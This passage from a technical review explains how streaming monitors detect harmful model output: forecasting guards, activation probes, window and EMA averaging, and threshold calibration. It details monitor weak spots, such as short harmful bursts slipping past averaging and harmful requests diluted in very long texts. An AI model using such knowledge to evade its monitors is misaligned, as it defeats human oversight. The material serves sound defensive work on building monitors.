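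The target for a prefix is the expected harm of the completed response, averaged over the ways the prefix might continue. To estimate this, four models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) each write four continuations. Qwen3Guard then judges the 16 completed responses, and the average of its verdicts is the label. If 12 of the 16 are judged harmful, the label is 0.75. The last token of each response gets the original human or dataset label instead. The guard learns to match these labels using ordinary cross-entropy, which is now the right loss because an opening that turns harmful half the time should score 50%.

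The prompts and responses come from the training sets of four public safety datasets. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, with controversial content counted as unsafe.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Harmful responses stopped by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
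| Harmful responses missed altogether | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Tricky harmless responses flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The timing rows use the same 813 responses as before and have the same weakness, since a program that always fired at once would stop 100% on time. The last row, which comes from harmless responses that resemble harmful ones on the surface, shows that StreamGuard didn't get its better timing at this size by flagging everything. The comparison is less clear at the next size down, where StreamGuard with 3 billion parameters missed fewer harmful responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream with 4 billion (4.8% against 6.3%) but flagged more of the tricky harmless ones (6.0% against 4.9%). Their average F1 was the same.

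It's hard to know how much of the improvement is due to forecasting. The two guards start from different base models and learn from different data, and the six benchmarks include test sets from three of StreamGuard's four training datasets. On HarmBench, which StreamGuard didn't train on, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 85.0 and StreamGuard 83.3. A fair comparison would train the same base model on the same responses twice, once with each kind of label, but Kavumba and colleagues didn't do this.

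When the labels used the most harmful of the 16 verdicts instead of the average, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of harmful responses on time, but it flagged 6.8% of the tricky harmless ones and its average F1 fell to 79.0. It stopped 93.8% of harmful responses on time when the small Llama model alone wrote the continuations, and 85.9% when the small Qwen model alone wrote them. The forecast therefore depends partly on which models wrote the continuations. If the monitored model produces harmful text less often than they do, StreamGuard will overestimate the danger.

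Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because labelling every token of a 400-token response requires 6,400 continuations, and the guard must judge each one. Most of this seems unnecessary, since a version trained on labels at about every eighth token had the same average F1 as the main version. The labels are attached to stretches of text rather than token numbers, so builders can reuse them for guards that split text differently. A version based on Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained on labels made for Llama, had an average F1 of 81.3 and missed only 3.5% of the harmful responses.

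The biggest objection to forecasting is about fairness rather than accuracy. A forecaster will sometimes stop a response that would have been harmless, such as one that opens like a bomb recipe but then turns into a refusal. This hardly matters if the alarm only sends the response to a better checker, but it is more serious if the alarm ends the conversation. Forecasting also makes appeals and audits awkward, because a reviewer may find nothing wrong with the stopped text.

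### Reusing a guard trained on complete responses

The option that takes the least labour is to reuse a guard built for complete responses, since many already exist and no new labels are needed. A builder could run the guard repeatedly on the text so far as the response grows. Li and colleagues tested this with four guards they had trained on complete responses from FineHarm. The table shows the results when each guard judged every prefix.

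| Guard | Macro F1, complete response | Macro F1, every prefix | Harmless responses flagged, complete | Harmless responses flagged, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

The main problem with such guards here is false alarms. The largest guard flagged more than a third of the harmless responses. Li and colleagues had expected the guards to stop harmful responses too late.

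One reason is that these guards were trained only on complete texts, with labels that took the endings into account, so they classify half a response as if it were the whole. For example, if an answer about phishing explains how the trick works before advising how to avoid it, the first half looks like a phishing tutorial. Another reason is that judging every prefix gives a guard many more chances to raise a false alarm.

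The second problem comes from the alarm rule, and stricter rules can reduce it. Li and colleagues let each guard wait for several suspicious prefixes, and chose the best settings on separate validation data. For the two larger Qwen guards, the best settings were the strictest they tried (ten prefixes, each scoring above 0.9), so an even stricter rule might have done better. Oddly, the 7-billion-parameter guard also did worse on complete responses than guards a fraction of its size. The bottom row may therefore overstate how much performance is lost by reusing a guard, though the gap appears in every row.

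*NExT-Guard* (2026) reuses a guard trained on complete responses, on the premise that the guard's activations already contain signals about individual tokens, even if its final verdict doesn't show them. The method looks for these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The score at each token then comes from features that tend to be active in harmful text. This avoids both token labels and training a new detector. But the builder needs a suitable sparse autoencoder, which doesn't exist for every model, and must still choose the features using examples of harmful and harmless text. A feature chosen this way may respond to a topic, such as explosives, rather than to harmful advice about it.

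### Choosing a detector

A company that runs its own model has good reason to start with a probe. A probe adds almost no computation and can be trained on response labels alone with the softmax-weighted loss. It has to be retrained for each new model, but it is small enough that this is only a minor nuisance. Its errors also seem to differ from those of a guard. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe's ranking of attacks agreed less with an external classifier's ranking than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, so a company that can run both a probe and a guard has a reason to combine them.

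Builders without access to activations must choose among guards. Qwen3Guard-Stream is the easiest to try because the Qwen Team has released it publicly. It fits a service that wants to stop a response only once the text itself has become harmful, and to show where that happened. A forecaster like StreamGuard makes more sense where even a sentence of harmful text would do serious harm, or where an alarm leads to a second check rather than a cut-off. Running an existing guard on prefixes is fine for a prototype, as long as the builder measures false alarms on unfinished text.

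Token labels like those in FineHarm or Obeso and colleagues' work are worth the effort when someone needs to see the exact words, for example to highlight a doubtful citation. The choice of labels also affects the scores that the next stage of the monitor receives. Every token after Qwen3Guard's boundary is labeled "unsafe", so a good detector's scores should rise and stay high. FineHarm labels "the" and "with" as harmless even in the middle of a bomb recipe, so the scores of a detector that learned those labels perfectly would jump up and down from word to word. An average over recent tokens would suit the steady scores better, and a running count would suit the jumping ones better.

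The published scores aren't enough to choose between a probe and a guard, because they were measured differently. Cunningham and colleagues measured successful attacks about weapons at a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The guard papers report F1 on datasets covering many kinds of harm, and the guards often flag several per cent of harmless responses. A builder should run both on the same responses, with thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate.

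## Averaging scores over a window

A detector's scores fluctuate from token to token, even in text that is harmful throughout. Averaging the last M scores removes much of this noise, because random highs and lows partly cancel while a lasting shift remains. Averaging also delays detection, because when harmful text begins, most of the scores in the window still come from the harmless text before it.

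The table gives five rules for combining scores, with sₜ again standing for the score of token t.

| Rule | Combined value at token t | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Window mean | (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M | The last M scores |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁ | One number |
| Maximum of window means | The highest window mean so far | The last M scores and the maximum |
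| Attention-weighted window | Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ over the last w tokens, with learned weights aⱼ and values vⱼ | The last w weights and values |
| Two risky tokens in a row | The lower of sₜ and sₜ₋₁ | The previous score |

### The window mean

In the artificial example, each score has a standard deviation of 1, and harmful text raises the average score from 0 to 1. The mean of M independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√M, which is 0.25 for a window of 16 tokens. A threshold of 0.75 is therefore three standard deviations above the harmless average, and a harmless window crosses it with probability 0.00135. A single harmless token crosses a threshold of 3 with the same probability, so the two monitors can be compared fairly at these thresholds.

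When a harmful stretch begins, each new token pushes a harmless one out of the window and raises the expected mean by 1/16, so the mean is expected to reach 0.75 after 12 harmful tokens. Noise makes the alarm come a few tokens earlier or later. The single-token monitor takes 44 tokens on average to raise an alarm. It also misses about 10% of harmful stretches of 100 tokens, while the window mean misses fewer than one in 50,000.

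Averaging makes short bursts of harmful text hard to detect. Four harmful tokens raise the expected mean only to 0.25, and a window that contains all four crosses the threshold about 2.3% of the time. Four tokens are enough for a slur or most of a password, so a service that needs to catch these also needs another check, such as a list of forbidden strings. Averaging also reduces false alarms from single extreme scores. If the other 15 scores average zero, one token must score 12 to set off the alarm.

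The next table varies the window length, with the threshold always three standard deviations above the harmless average.

| Window length | Threshold | Harmful tokens until the expected mean reaches it | Chance that an entirely harmful window crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Never | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.5 | Never | 16% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 12 | 84% |
| 64 | 0.375 | 24 | Over 99.99% |
| 256 | 0.1875 | 48 | Over 99.99% |

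The third column is 3√M for windows of at least 9 tokens. In shorter windows the threshold is higher than the average harmful score, so the alarm goes off only if random variation pushes the window's average above the threshold. Quadrupling the window only doubles the delay, but it also makes bursts harder to catch.

The right window length depends on how far harmful text shifts the score. If the shift is δ instead of 1, the expected mean takes 3√M/δ tokens to reach the threshold, and it can reach it only if the window holds at least 9/δ² tokens. Halving the shift from 1 to 0.5 raises this minimum from 9 tokens to 36. The builder rarely knows the shift in advance, which is one reason to use CUSUM, a rule that does not need a fixed window.

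### Correlated scores

The arithmetic so far assumes that each token brings fresh information. Suppose instead that neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further token (0.25 for tokens two apart, 0.125 for three). The variance of the mean of 16 scores is then

(1/16) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/16) × 0.5ᵏ], summed over k from 1 to 15.

The variance comes to 0.172, so the standard deviation is 0.41 instead of 0.25. The threshold of 0.75 is now only 1.8 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the chance that a harmless window crosses it rises from 0.13% to about 3.5%. The 16 tokens carry about as much information as six independent ones.

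Raising the threshold back to three standard deviations would put it at 1.24, above the average harmful score, so an entirely harmful window would cross it only 28% of the time. A longer window works better. With 64 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.21 and the threshold is 0.64, which the expected mean reaches after about 41 harmful tokens, compared with 24 if the scores were uncorrelated.

Builders can measure the correlation on harmless responses, but it is simpler to compute the window means on those responses and measure how much they vary. The formula is mostly useful for showing why the spread of individual scores is a poor basis for the threshold.

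### Averaging logits or probabilities

A monitor can average a trained detector's logits or the corresponding probabilities, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose half the tokens in a window have a logit of +4 (a probability of 98%) and the other half have a logit of −6 (0.2%), as might happen if the detector responds only to nouns. The mean logit is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%, but the mean probability is 49%.

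When logits are averaged, very harmless tokens can cancel out harmful ones, and one extreme token can shift the mean a lot. Averaging probabilities instead means that no token can move the mean of 16 by more than 1/16, but logits of 5 and 15 then count almost the same, because both convert to probabilities near 1. Cunningham and colleagues average logits. A builder can use either, as long as the threshold comes from the same kind of average.

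### The exponential moving average

An EMA moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new score. The newest score has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), and so on, so old scores fade gradually instead of dropping out after M tokens.

With independent scores, the variance of an EMA is α/(2 − α) times that of a single score. Setting this equal to 1/M, the corresponding ratio for the mean of an M-token window, gives α = 2/(M + 1). An EMA with α = 2/17 therefore has the same variance as a 16-token window. An EMA with α = 0.5 matches a three-token window and gives 87.5% of the total weight to the last three scores. The term "EMA" in a paper can therefore refer to very different amounts of smoothing.

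At a weight of 2/17, the EMA and the 16-token mean respond to sustained harm at nearly the same speed. The expected EMA is 0.748 after 11 harmful tokens and passes 0.75 at the twelfth. They differ more on bursts. Four harmful tokens raise the EMA to 0.39 but the window mean to 0.25, because the EMA gives recent scores more weight. For the same reason, a single token can set off the alarm with a score of 6.4 under the EMA, compared with 12 under the window mean. After a burst, the EMA falls by about 12% per token. The window mean stays high until the burst starts to leave the window, then returns to its old level within four tokens.

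Cunningham and colleagues chose the EMA for their running system because it stores only one number per response. Sixteen numbers would also take little memory compared with what the model itself stores, but a single number is easier to handle in software that generates thousands of responses at once, each at a different point.

### Two in a row and other variants

Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which is the same as applying the threshold to the lower of the last two scores. A single token therefore can't cause an alarm, however high it scores. The rule suits this guard because it learns to give steady scores. It would work badly with a detector trained on FineHarm's labels, because low scores would often fall between the high ones.

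The table compares it with the other rules on the artificial example. When the scores are independent, each rule has a 0.13% chance of crossing its threshold at a harmless token.

| Rule | Threshold | Chance of crossing in text that is harmful throughout | Chance in harmless text with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score only | 3 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Two in a row | 1.79 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
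| EMA, weight 0.5 | 1.73 | 10% | 1.0% |
| EMA, weight 2/17 | 0.75 | 84% | 3.1% |
| Mean of 16 tokens | 0.75 | 84% | 3.5% |

The two-in-a-row rule takes about 26 harmful tokens on average to fire, which is faster than the single-token monitor but about twice as slow as the window mean. However, the last column shows that the more a rule relies on averaging, the more its performance drops when the scores are correlated.

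The maximum of window means crosses the threshold at the same token as the first window mean to do so, so it is not really a separate alarm. It is useful when a builder needs a single number for a whole text, for example to train a probe or set a threshold.

An attention-weighted window lets the detector learn how much weight to give each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built. From the activations at each token, the probe computes a value and an attention score, then weights the value by e raised to the attention score. Suppose a window of ten tokens has nine filler words with values and attention scores of 0, and one telling word with a value of 2 and an attention score of 3. The plain mean of the values is 0.2. The telling word has a weight of about 20 and each filler word has a weight of 1, so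 the weighted mean is 1.38. Attention weighting helps with short bursts, but it also brings back the risk that one misjudged token decides the outcome.

Attention can also run over the whole text instead of a window. Kramár and colleagues show that this needs no growing memory, because the weighted average A can be updated as

Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ + βₙ(vₙ − Aₙ₋₁),

where βₙ is the new token's weight divided by the sum of all weights so far. The probe has to store two numbers, the average and the sum (or its logarithm, to prevent overflow), for each set of attention weights. This looks like an EMA, but βₙ shrinks as the text grows. If all tokens have equal attention scores, the ten-thousandth token moves the average by only one ten-thousandth of the difference.

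### The first few tokens

The window is not full until the M-th token, and averaging only the scores available before then causes many false alarms. The first average is a single score and is just as noisy, so in the artificial example a harmless first token crosses a threshold of 0.75 with probability 23%. About 31% of harmless responses would cause an alarm within their first 15 tokens.

There are several better options:

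- Wait for M tokens. This is simple, but the monitor cannot fire during the first 15 tokens.
- Raise the threshold while the window fills. With t scores so far, a threshold of 3/√t keeps the chance of a false crossing at 0.13% per token. If the response is harmful from the start, the expected mean exceeds this threshold after 9 tokens, sooner than the usual 12, because no harmless scores hold the average down.
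- Fill the empty places with a typical harmless score. The monitor then behaves as if harmless text had come before the response.
- Score the prompt as well, so that the window is usually full when the response begins. The drawback is that a worrying but legitimate question raises the first few averages of the answer.

An EMA's starting value can cause the same problem. Kramár and colleagues start theirs at zero. That suits the artificial example, where zero is the harmless average, but a logit of zero means a probability of 50%. If harmless tokens typically have logits around −4, an EMA with weight 0.5 goes to −2, −3 and −3.5 over the first three tokens. The EMA would then often be highest at the first token of a harmless text, whatever the text is about. Starting at the average harmless logit avoids this.

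During training, Cunningham and colleagues exclude the positions before the sixteenth token from the loss. If an exchange is shorter than 16 tokens, they average all its scores into a single prediction.

### Averaging during training

Averaging can also help during training. Without it, a probe can achieve a low softmax-weighted loss on a harmful response by giving one token a high logit, perhaps a chemical name that also appears in textbooks. Cunningham and colleagues average logits over 16 tokens, so if the other 15 logits in the window are −4, that token would need a logit of 124 to raise the mean to +4. The probe therefore has to use evidence from many tokens.

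This may explain why their probe did best with both the averaging and the weighted loss. As they lengthened the window from a single token, the share of successful attacks fell until around 16 tokens, then rose again.

A window of 16 tokens is a reasonable default for similar work, but it won't suit every task. The test attacks sought detailed help with weapons, so a successful one would usually produce a long harmful passage. An insult filter would probably need a shorter window. The experiments also changed how the researchers trained the probe, so they do not show how much smoothing would improve an existing probe.

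Cunningham and colleagues did not try an EMA in training and switched to one only for evaluation and use. The arithmetic above suggests that the switch does little harm if the weight is close to 2/17. A monitor trained with a 16-token mean but run with an EMA weight of 0.5 produces much noisier averages than it did in training.

### Short requests in very long texts

Averaging over the whole text removes the most noise, but it fails when the harmful part is a small fraction of the total. Kramár and colleagues measured the extent of this failure using probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not on its outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about monitoring responses. The training prompts were short. For the long test prompts, they added large amounts of computer code to a short request, placing harmful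 requests at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe and rule | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of the whole text | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention over the whole text | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Attention-weighted windows of 10 tokens, highest value | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
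| Linear probe, highest value of an EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |

The third row is the probe the team selected for its further experiments. The rules did about equally well on short attacks, so the differences on long attacks come mainly from length.

The first row shows the effect of dilution. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt moves the mean by about a nine-thousandth of the difference between harmful and harmless scores. Attention can in principle make up for this, but the request's tokens would need attention scores about 9 points above the rest to get half of the total weight, and training on short prompts never requires such a gap. When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long prompts too, it missed only 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

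The EMA missed the fewest attacks in the table, but it flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts. This is weaker evidence against EMAs than it seems, because the researchers used a weight of 0.5, equivalent to a three-token window, and then took the highest value over hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the artificial example, such an EMA would peak at about 2.7 over 900,000 harmless tokens, far above the average harmful score of 1. The researchers also trained the probe on whole-text means and switched to the EMA only afterwards. They did not test an EMA with a weight near 0.1 on a probe trained with windows, which might have done much better.

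Part of the gap between the last two rows also reflects where the thresholds happened to fall. Kramár and colleagues set them on short prompts, using a formula that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. In an earlier version of the formula, the ratio was fifty to one. With those stricter thresholds the EMA flagged 4.19% of harmless long prompts and missed 4.76% of attacks, while the selected probe flagged 0.37% and missed 9.96%. So neither rule was better on both counts, though the selected probe's lower false-alarm rate matters more where attacks are rare. (The percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, in which case 3.03% and 1.73% differ by three prompts.)

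Another comparison in the paper supports averaging during training. Kramár and colleagues tested two attention probes that, in use, both took the highest single-token value with no averaging. The probe trained with ordinary whole-text attention missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The one trained with ten-token windows missed 1.73% of the attacks and flagged 1.85% of the harmless prompts. Training with windows seems to produce fewer stray high scores. However, a version of the second probe with 20 sets of attention weights instead of 10 flagged 6.53% of the harmless prompts, and the results for this combination varied a lot between training runs.

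### What happens on responses

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared similar rules on model responses. They used two known jailbreaks on the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and scored the responses as they grew. The test set had 346 harmful and 172 safe responses. Position here is the fraction of the response completed when the first alarm came.

| Score computed from | Harmful responses caught | Median position of the first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
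|---|---|---|---|
| The latest token | 61.8% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| The mean of all tokens so far | 90.8% | 0.29 | 8.1% |
| Attention over all tokens so far | 82.4% | 0.15 | 4.7% |
| The highest mean of 16 tokens | 91.3% | 0.14 | 1.7% |

The 16-token window was best in every column. The whole-text mean caught nearly as many harmful responses. It did much better than in the Gemini test, where its miss rate was 99%, because these texts were short, averaging about 440 tokens including the prompt. But it took longer to flag them because early harmless tokens stay in the average. The whole-text mean was slightly better than the window at judging completed responses, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.971, so a builder who chose a rule by its accuracy on finished texts would have picked the wrong one for streaming.

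These figures are less precise than they look because the samples were small. Guan and colleagues set the streaming thresholds using only 28 safe responses, and 1.7% of the safe test responses is three responses. They also trained a separate probe for each rule. The latest-token probe learned only from the final tokens of complete texts, so its poor performance in the middle of a response may be due as much to its training as to the lack of averaging.

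The window still beat the other probe rules on a harder test, in which Guan and colleagues took responses written by two smaller models and ran them through the 32-billion-parameter model to get activations. On responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 16-token probe caught 76.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 8.3% of the safe ones, while the whole-text mean caught 2.4% of the harmful ones. On a small reasoning model's output, which includes long stretches of working before the answer, the 16-token probe caught 58.7% and the whole-text mean 31.1%. Both results are poor, which suggests that no averaging rule can fix a probe whose scores no longer separate harmful text from harmless text.

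### Requiring several windows to agree

A harmless conversation about biology can mention anthrax often enough to push a 16-token average over the threshold. He, Sel and colleagues (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, 2026) tried to reduce such false alarms by changing how the probe is trained. Their method builds on Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which two of them had also worked on.

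One part of the method computes the mean score of every 16-token window in an exchange, then averages the eight highest means into a single score. Training compares this score with the label of the whole exchange. To match the label, the eight highest means must all be high in a harmful exchange and low in a harmless one.

The second part is a penalty, applied only to harmless exchanges, equal to a variance of the window means that gives suspicious windows more weight. If 90 windows of a harmless chat each have a mean logit of −4 and ten have +2, the ordinary variance is 3.2 and the weighted variance is 8.7. The penalty is multiplied by 0.01 in the loss, so it adds 0.09 here, compared with 2.13 from the ordinary loss on the top eight windows. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well generally lowered accuracy, presumably because real harm often comes in separate pieces, such as a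 request followed much later by details.

He and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of harmful exchanges caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. They averaged on a logarithmic scale, which gives the lowest rates more weight. The table shows the results on biology, where 100 is a perfect score.

| Training method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
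|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Eight highest windows and the penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

These gains are large, and most of them come from the first part. The gain on chemistry was much smaller, about two to three points in total, and for Llama it was about as large as the variation between training runs.

It's doubtful, though, that the method works because it stops the probe relying on isolated tokens, which is the reason the paper gives. Windows that end at neighbouring tokens share 15 of their 16 scores, so one very high score raises 16 windows by the same amount, and all eight of the highest windows may contain the same token. Eight neighbouring windows together span only 23 tokens. Non-overlapping windows would test the idea better. The method may help mainly because the loss is computed once per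 exchange, from the highest-scoring region, instead of separately at every position.

He and colleagues did test the keyword problem directly, with 448 innocent requests that each mention a dangerous agent or a similar term, for instance in a crossword clue or a translation. All the probes did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests. The new method beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.5 points of AUC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. It still raised false alarms on long technical discussions, and on players asking how to spread a virus in the game *Plague Inc.*

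The attention-weighted windows from the Gemini work had mixed results in the same tests. They scored 19.6 against the new method's 68.3 on one set of biology conversations with Llama, but 97.2 against 95.2 on another biology set with Gemma. On texts of around 300 tokens covering medical, legal and other high-stakes topics, rules that use the whole text often did better than either. A builder should therefore compare rules on texts of the length and subject that the service produces.

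The amount of smoothing applied after training also affected accuracy. He and colleagues smoothed the scores with an EMA and, on Llama, tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, equivalent to windows of about 19, 6, 3 and 2 tokens. Accuracy fell with each increase in weight, for both training methods and in both chemistry and biology, so a weight below 0.1 might have done better. However, their accuracy measure ignores when the alarm came, so it does not account for the longer delay that a lower weight brings.

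## Setting the alarm threshold

Builders should set the threshold using whole responses rather than single tokens or windows, because small per-token error rates add up over a long response.

### Many chances to misfire

If each harmless token has an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, the monitor interrupts 86% of harmless 2,000-token responses. To interrupt only 0.1% of them, that chance would have to be about one in two million.

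Averaging over a window can still leave many false alarms. In the artificial example, the mean score of 16 harmless tokens exceeds a threshold of 0.75 with probability 0.135%. A 2,000-token response contains 125 non-overlapping windows of this length, and at least one of them exceeds the threshold in about 15% of harmless responses. Including the other 1,860 windows can only raise this figure. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2018), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums*, study formulas for this problem that stay accurate even for short windows. An approximation of this kind puts the figure for all windows between 55% and 60%.

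The same reasoning gives lower and upper limits for the threshold. Counting only non-overlapping windows sets it too low, and treating every window as a separate chance of a false alarm sets it too high. The table shows both limits for a target of false alarms on 0.1% of harmless 2,000-token responses. The last column uses the upper limit.

| Window length | Threshold | Harmful tokens until the expected mean reaches it | Chance that an entirely harmful window crosses |
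|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.08 to 1.22 | Never | 19% |
| 32 | 0.73 to 0.86 | 24 to 28 | 78% |
| 64 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 32 to 39 | 99.9% |
| 128 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 43 to 55 | Over 99.99% |
| 256 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 58 to 78 | Over 99.99% |

The 16-token window needs a threshold above the average harmful score of 1, so it would miss many harmful stretches. The 32-token window is a little faster than the 64-token one but misses about a fifth of entirely harmful windows. For this example, 64 tokens is a sensible choice.

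A better detector allows a shorter window. If harmful text raised the average score by 2 instead of 1, the shortest window that could reach its threshold would fall from about 24 tokens to 6. This is presumably why Cunningham and colleagues could use a 16-token window while flagging only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A builder should set the false-alarm limit before choosing the window, since a window that looks good at a 5% false-alarm rate may be useless at 0.1%.

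The false alarm rate also rises with response length. With a 64-token window and a threshold of about 0.57, a monitor would flag roughly 0.007% of harmless 200-token responses, 0.1% of 2,000-token responses and 1% of 20,000-token responses.

The response may not be the right unit for measuring false alarms. If each response has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with 20 responses has a chance of about 2%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this point about agents, which may attempt the same task several times. A 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts. If the attempts are not independent, the rate per attempt is a poor guide to the rate per task, which could be anywhere from 5% (if a false alarm on one attempt always means false alarms on all ten) to 50% (if no task ever has more than one). The builder has to decide what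 counts as one interruption and measure the rate of those interruptions directly.

### Calibrating on the highest value in each response

Since only the highest combined value in a response decides whether the alarm goes off, the builder can ignore individual tokens and work with one number per response:

1. Collect harmless responses that played no part in training the detector. They should come from the model and the kind of traffic that the monitor will face.
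2. Run the complete monitor on them, with the same window and the same treatment of the first few tokens as in the live service, and record the highest combined value in each response.
3. Sort these maxima and choose a threshold that only the permitted number of them exceed.
4. Check the false-alarm rate separately for short and long responses, for each language and for each major topic.

This procedure needs no formula to account for overlapping windows or correlated scores, because the maxima already reflect both. It also works however the scores are combined. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies the same rule to robots, taking the highest score from each successful episode and using those scores to set the alarm threshold.

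When the target false-alarm rate is low, a handful of responses determines the threshold. With 10,000 harmless responses and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest maximum score. If a few of the responses labeled harmless are really harmful, they are likely to be among those ten and will push the threshold up. Someone should read the 50 or so highest-scoring responses before trusting the threshold.

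Tied scores can also cause trouble. Some detectors produce only a few distinct values, and a guard's probabilities may round to exactly 1. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a warning system for agents, 25 of 48 calibrated monitors raised no alarm on any test run at a 10% false-alarm budget. So many successful calibration runs had reached the highest risk level that any threshold low enough to flag it would have exceeded the budget. An earlier version of the calculation used less precise numbers, which erased the tiny step meant to put the threshold just above the tied scores. This inflated both false alarms and recall for several monitors.

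The fourth step matters because a low overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of responses. Suppose 5% of a service's responses are in Vietnamese. The monitor could meet a target of 0.1% overall while flagging 2% of the harmless Vietnamese responses and none of the others. Gao found a small example of this with a text-based monitor for agents. At the stricter threshold, the monitor's only two false alarms came from tasks involving the chat program Slack, so it flagged 14% of harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of all harmless cases.

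One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) compares shared thresholds with separate ones for different roles within an agent's tool calls. The target was 2%, and the tests covered 24 combinations of a model and a tool suite not used in calibration. The separate thresholds stayed within the target in 19 combinations, a shared fixed threshold in 14, and a shared threshold from conformal risk control (explained below) in 12. However, each group needs enough calibration responses of its own, which can be hard to collect for rare languages.

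The threshold can also vary with position. The robot paper describes a band that follows the average path of the scores in successful episodes and widens where those scores vary more. Calibration then sets the band's height so that a successful episode stays below it with the desired probability. This would help a monitor whose scores are always high at the start of a response, though for most services, fixing that problem directly seems simpler. Schirmer and colleagues list using one threshold for every position as a limitation of their method.

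### Conformal risk control

A sample of harmless responses gives only an estimate of the false-alarm rate on future ones. Conformal risk control adds a correction for this. In the convention used here, where high scores mean danger, it picks the lowest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Here n is the number of harmless calibration responses, R is the share of them that trigger an alarm at that threshold, and ε is the target. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary response that always triggers an alarm. If m calibration responses trigger an alarm, the left side is (m + 1)/(n + 1).

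With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1%, m + 1 can be at most 10, so at most 9 calibration responses may trigger an alarm. With fewer than 999 responses, the left side exceeds 0.1% even when m is zero, so no threshold qualifies. The builder must then collect more data or accept a higher target.

The formula comes from ranking responses by their maximum scores. If a new harmless response comes from the same source as the 10,000 calibration responses, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 10,001. It raises an alarm when it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/10,001. This holds for any score distribution, even if neighbouring tokens are correlated. The responses do have to be interchangeable, however, so a thousand near-identical answers to one popular question don't count as a thousand responses.

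The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 10,000 responses, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.05% and 0.17%, and it will exceed the target nearly half the time. A builder who needs more certainty can choose a stricter threshold that meets the target with 95% confidence, but it will miss more harm. By Gao's exact calculation for independent responses, at most 4 of the 10,000 may then trigger an alarm, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 999 to 2,995.

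The same method can limit misses instead. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on unsafe responses and choose the least sensitive threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target. On mathematical solutions, this worked as intended but caused many false alarms. A single threshold can keep both the miss rate and the false alarm rate below their targets only if the detector separates safe from unsafe responses well enough.

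No version of the guarantee holds when the traffic changes. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an agent will obey planted instructions it has just read in a web page or message. Gao set the thresholds using 100 harmless cases, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. On 75 new harmless cases involving different tasks, the three main monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao estimates that if the new cases had resembled the old ones, the monitor at 18.7% would have had a 0.17% chance of doing at least that badly, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

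A chat service changes whenever its operator updates the model, revises its instructions or attracts a new group of users, so operators should keep sampling harmless responses and recalibrate after any major change. They should also use separate data for choosing the window and for setting the final threshold, because trying ten designs on one calibration set and keeping the one that looks best tends to produce a threshold that is too low.

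### Evidence that accumulates token by token

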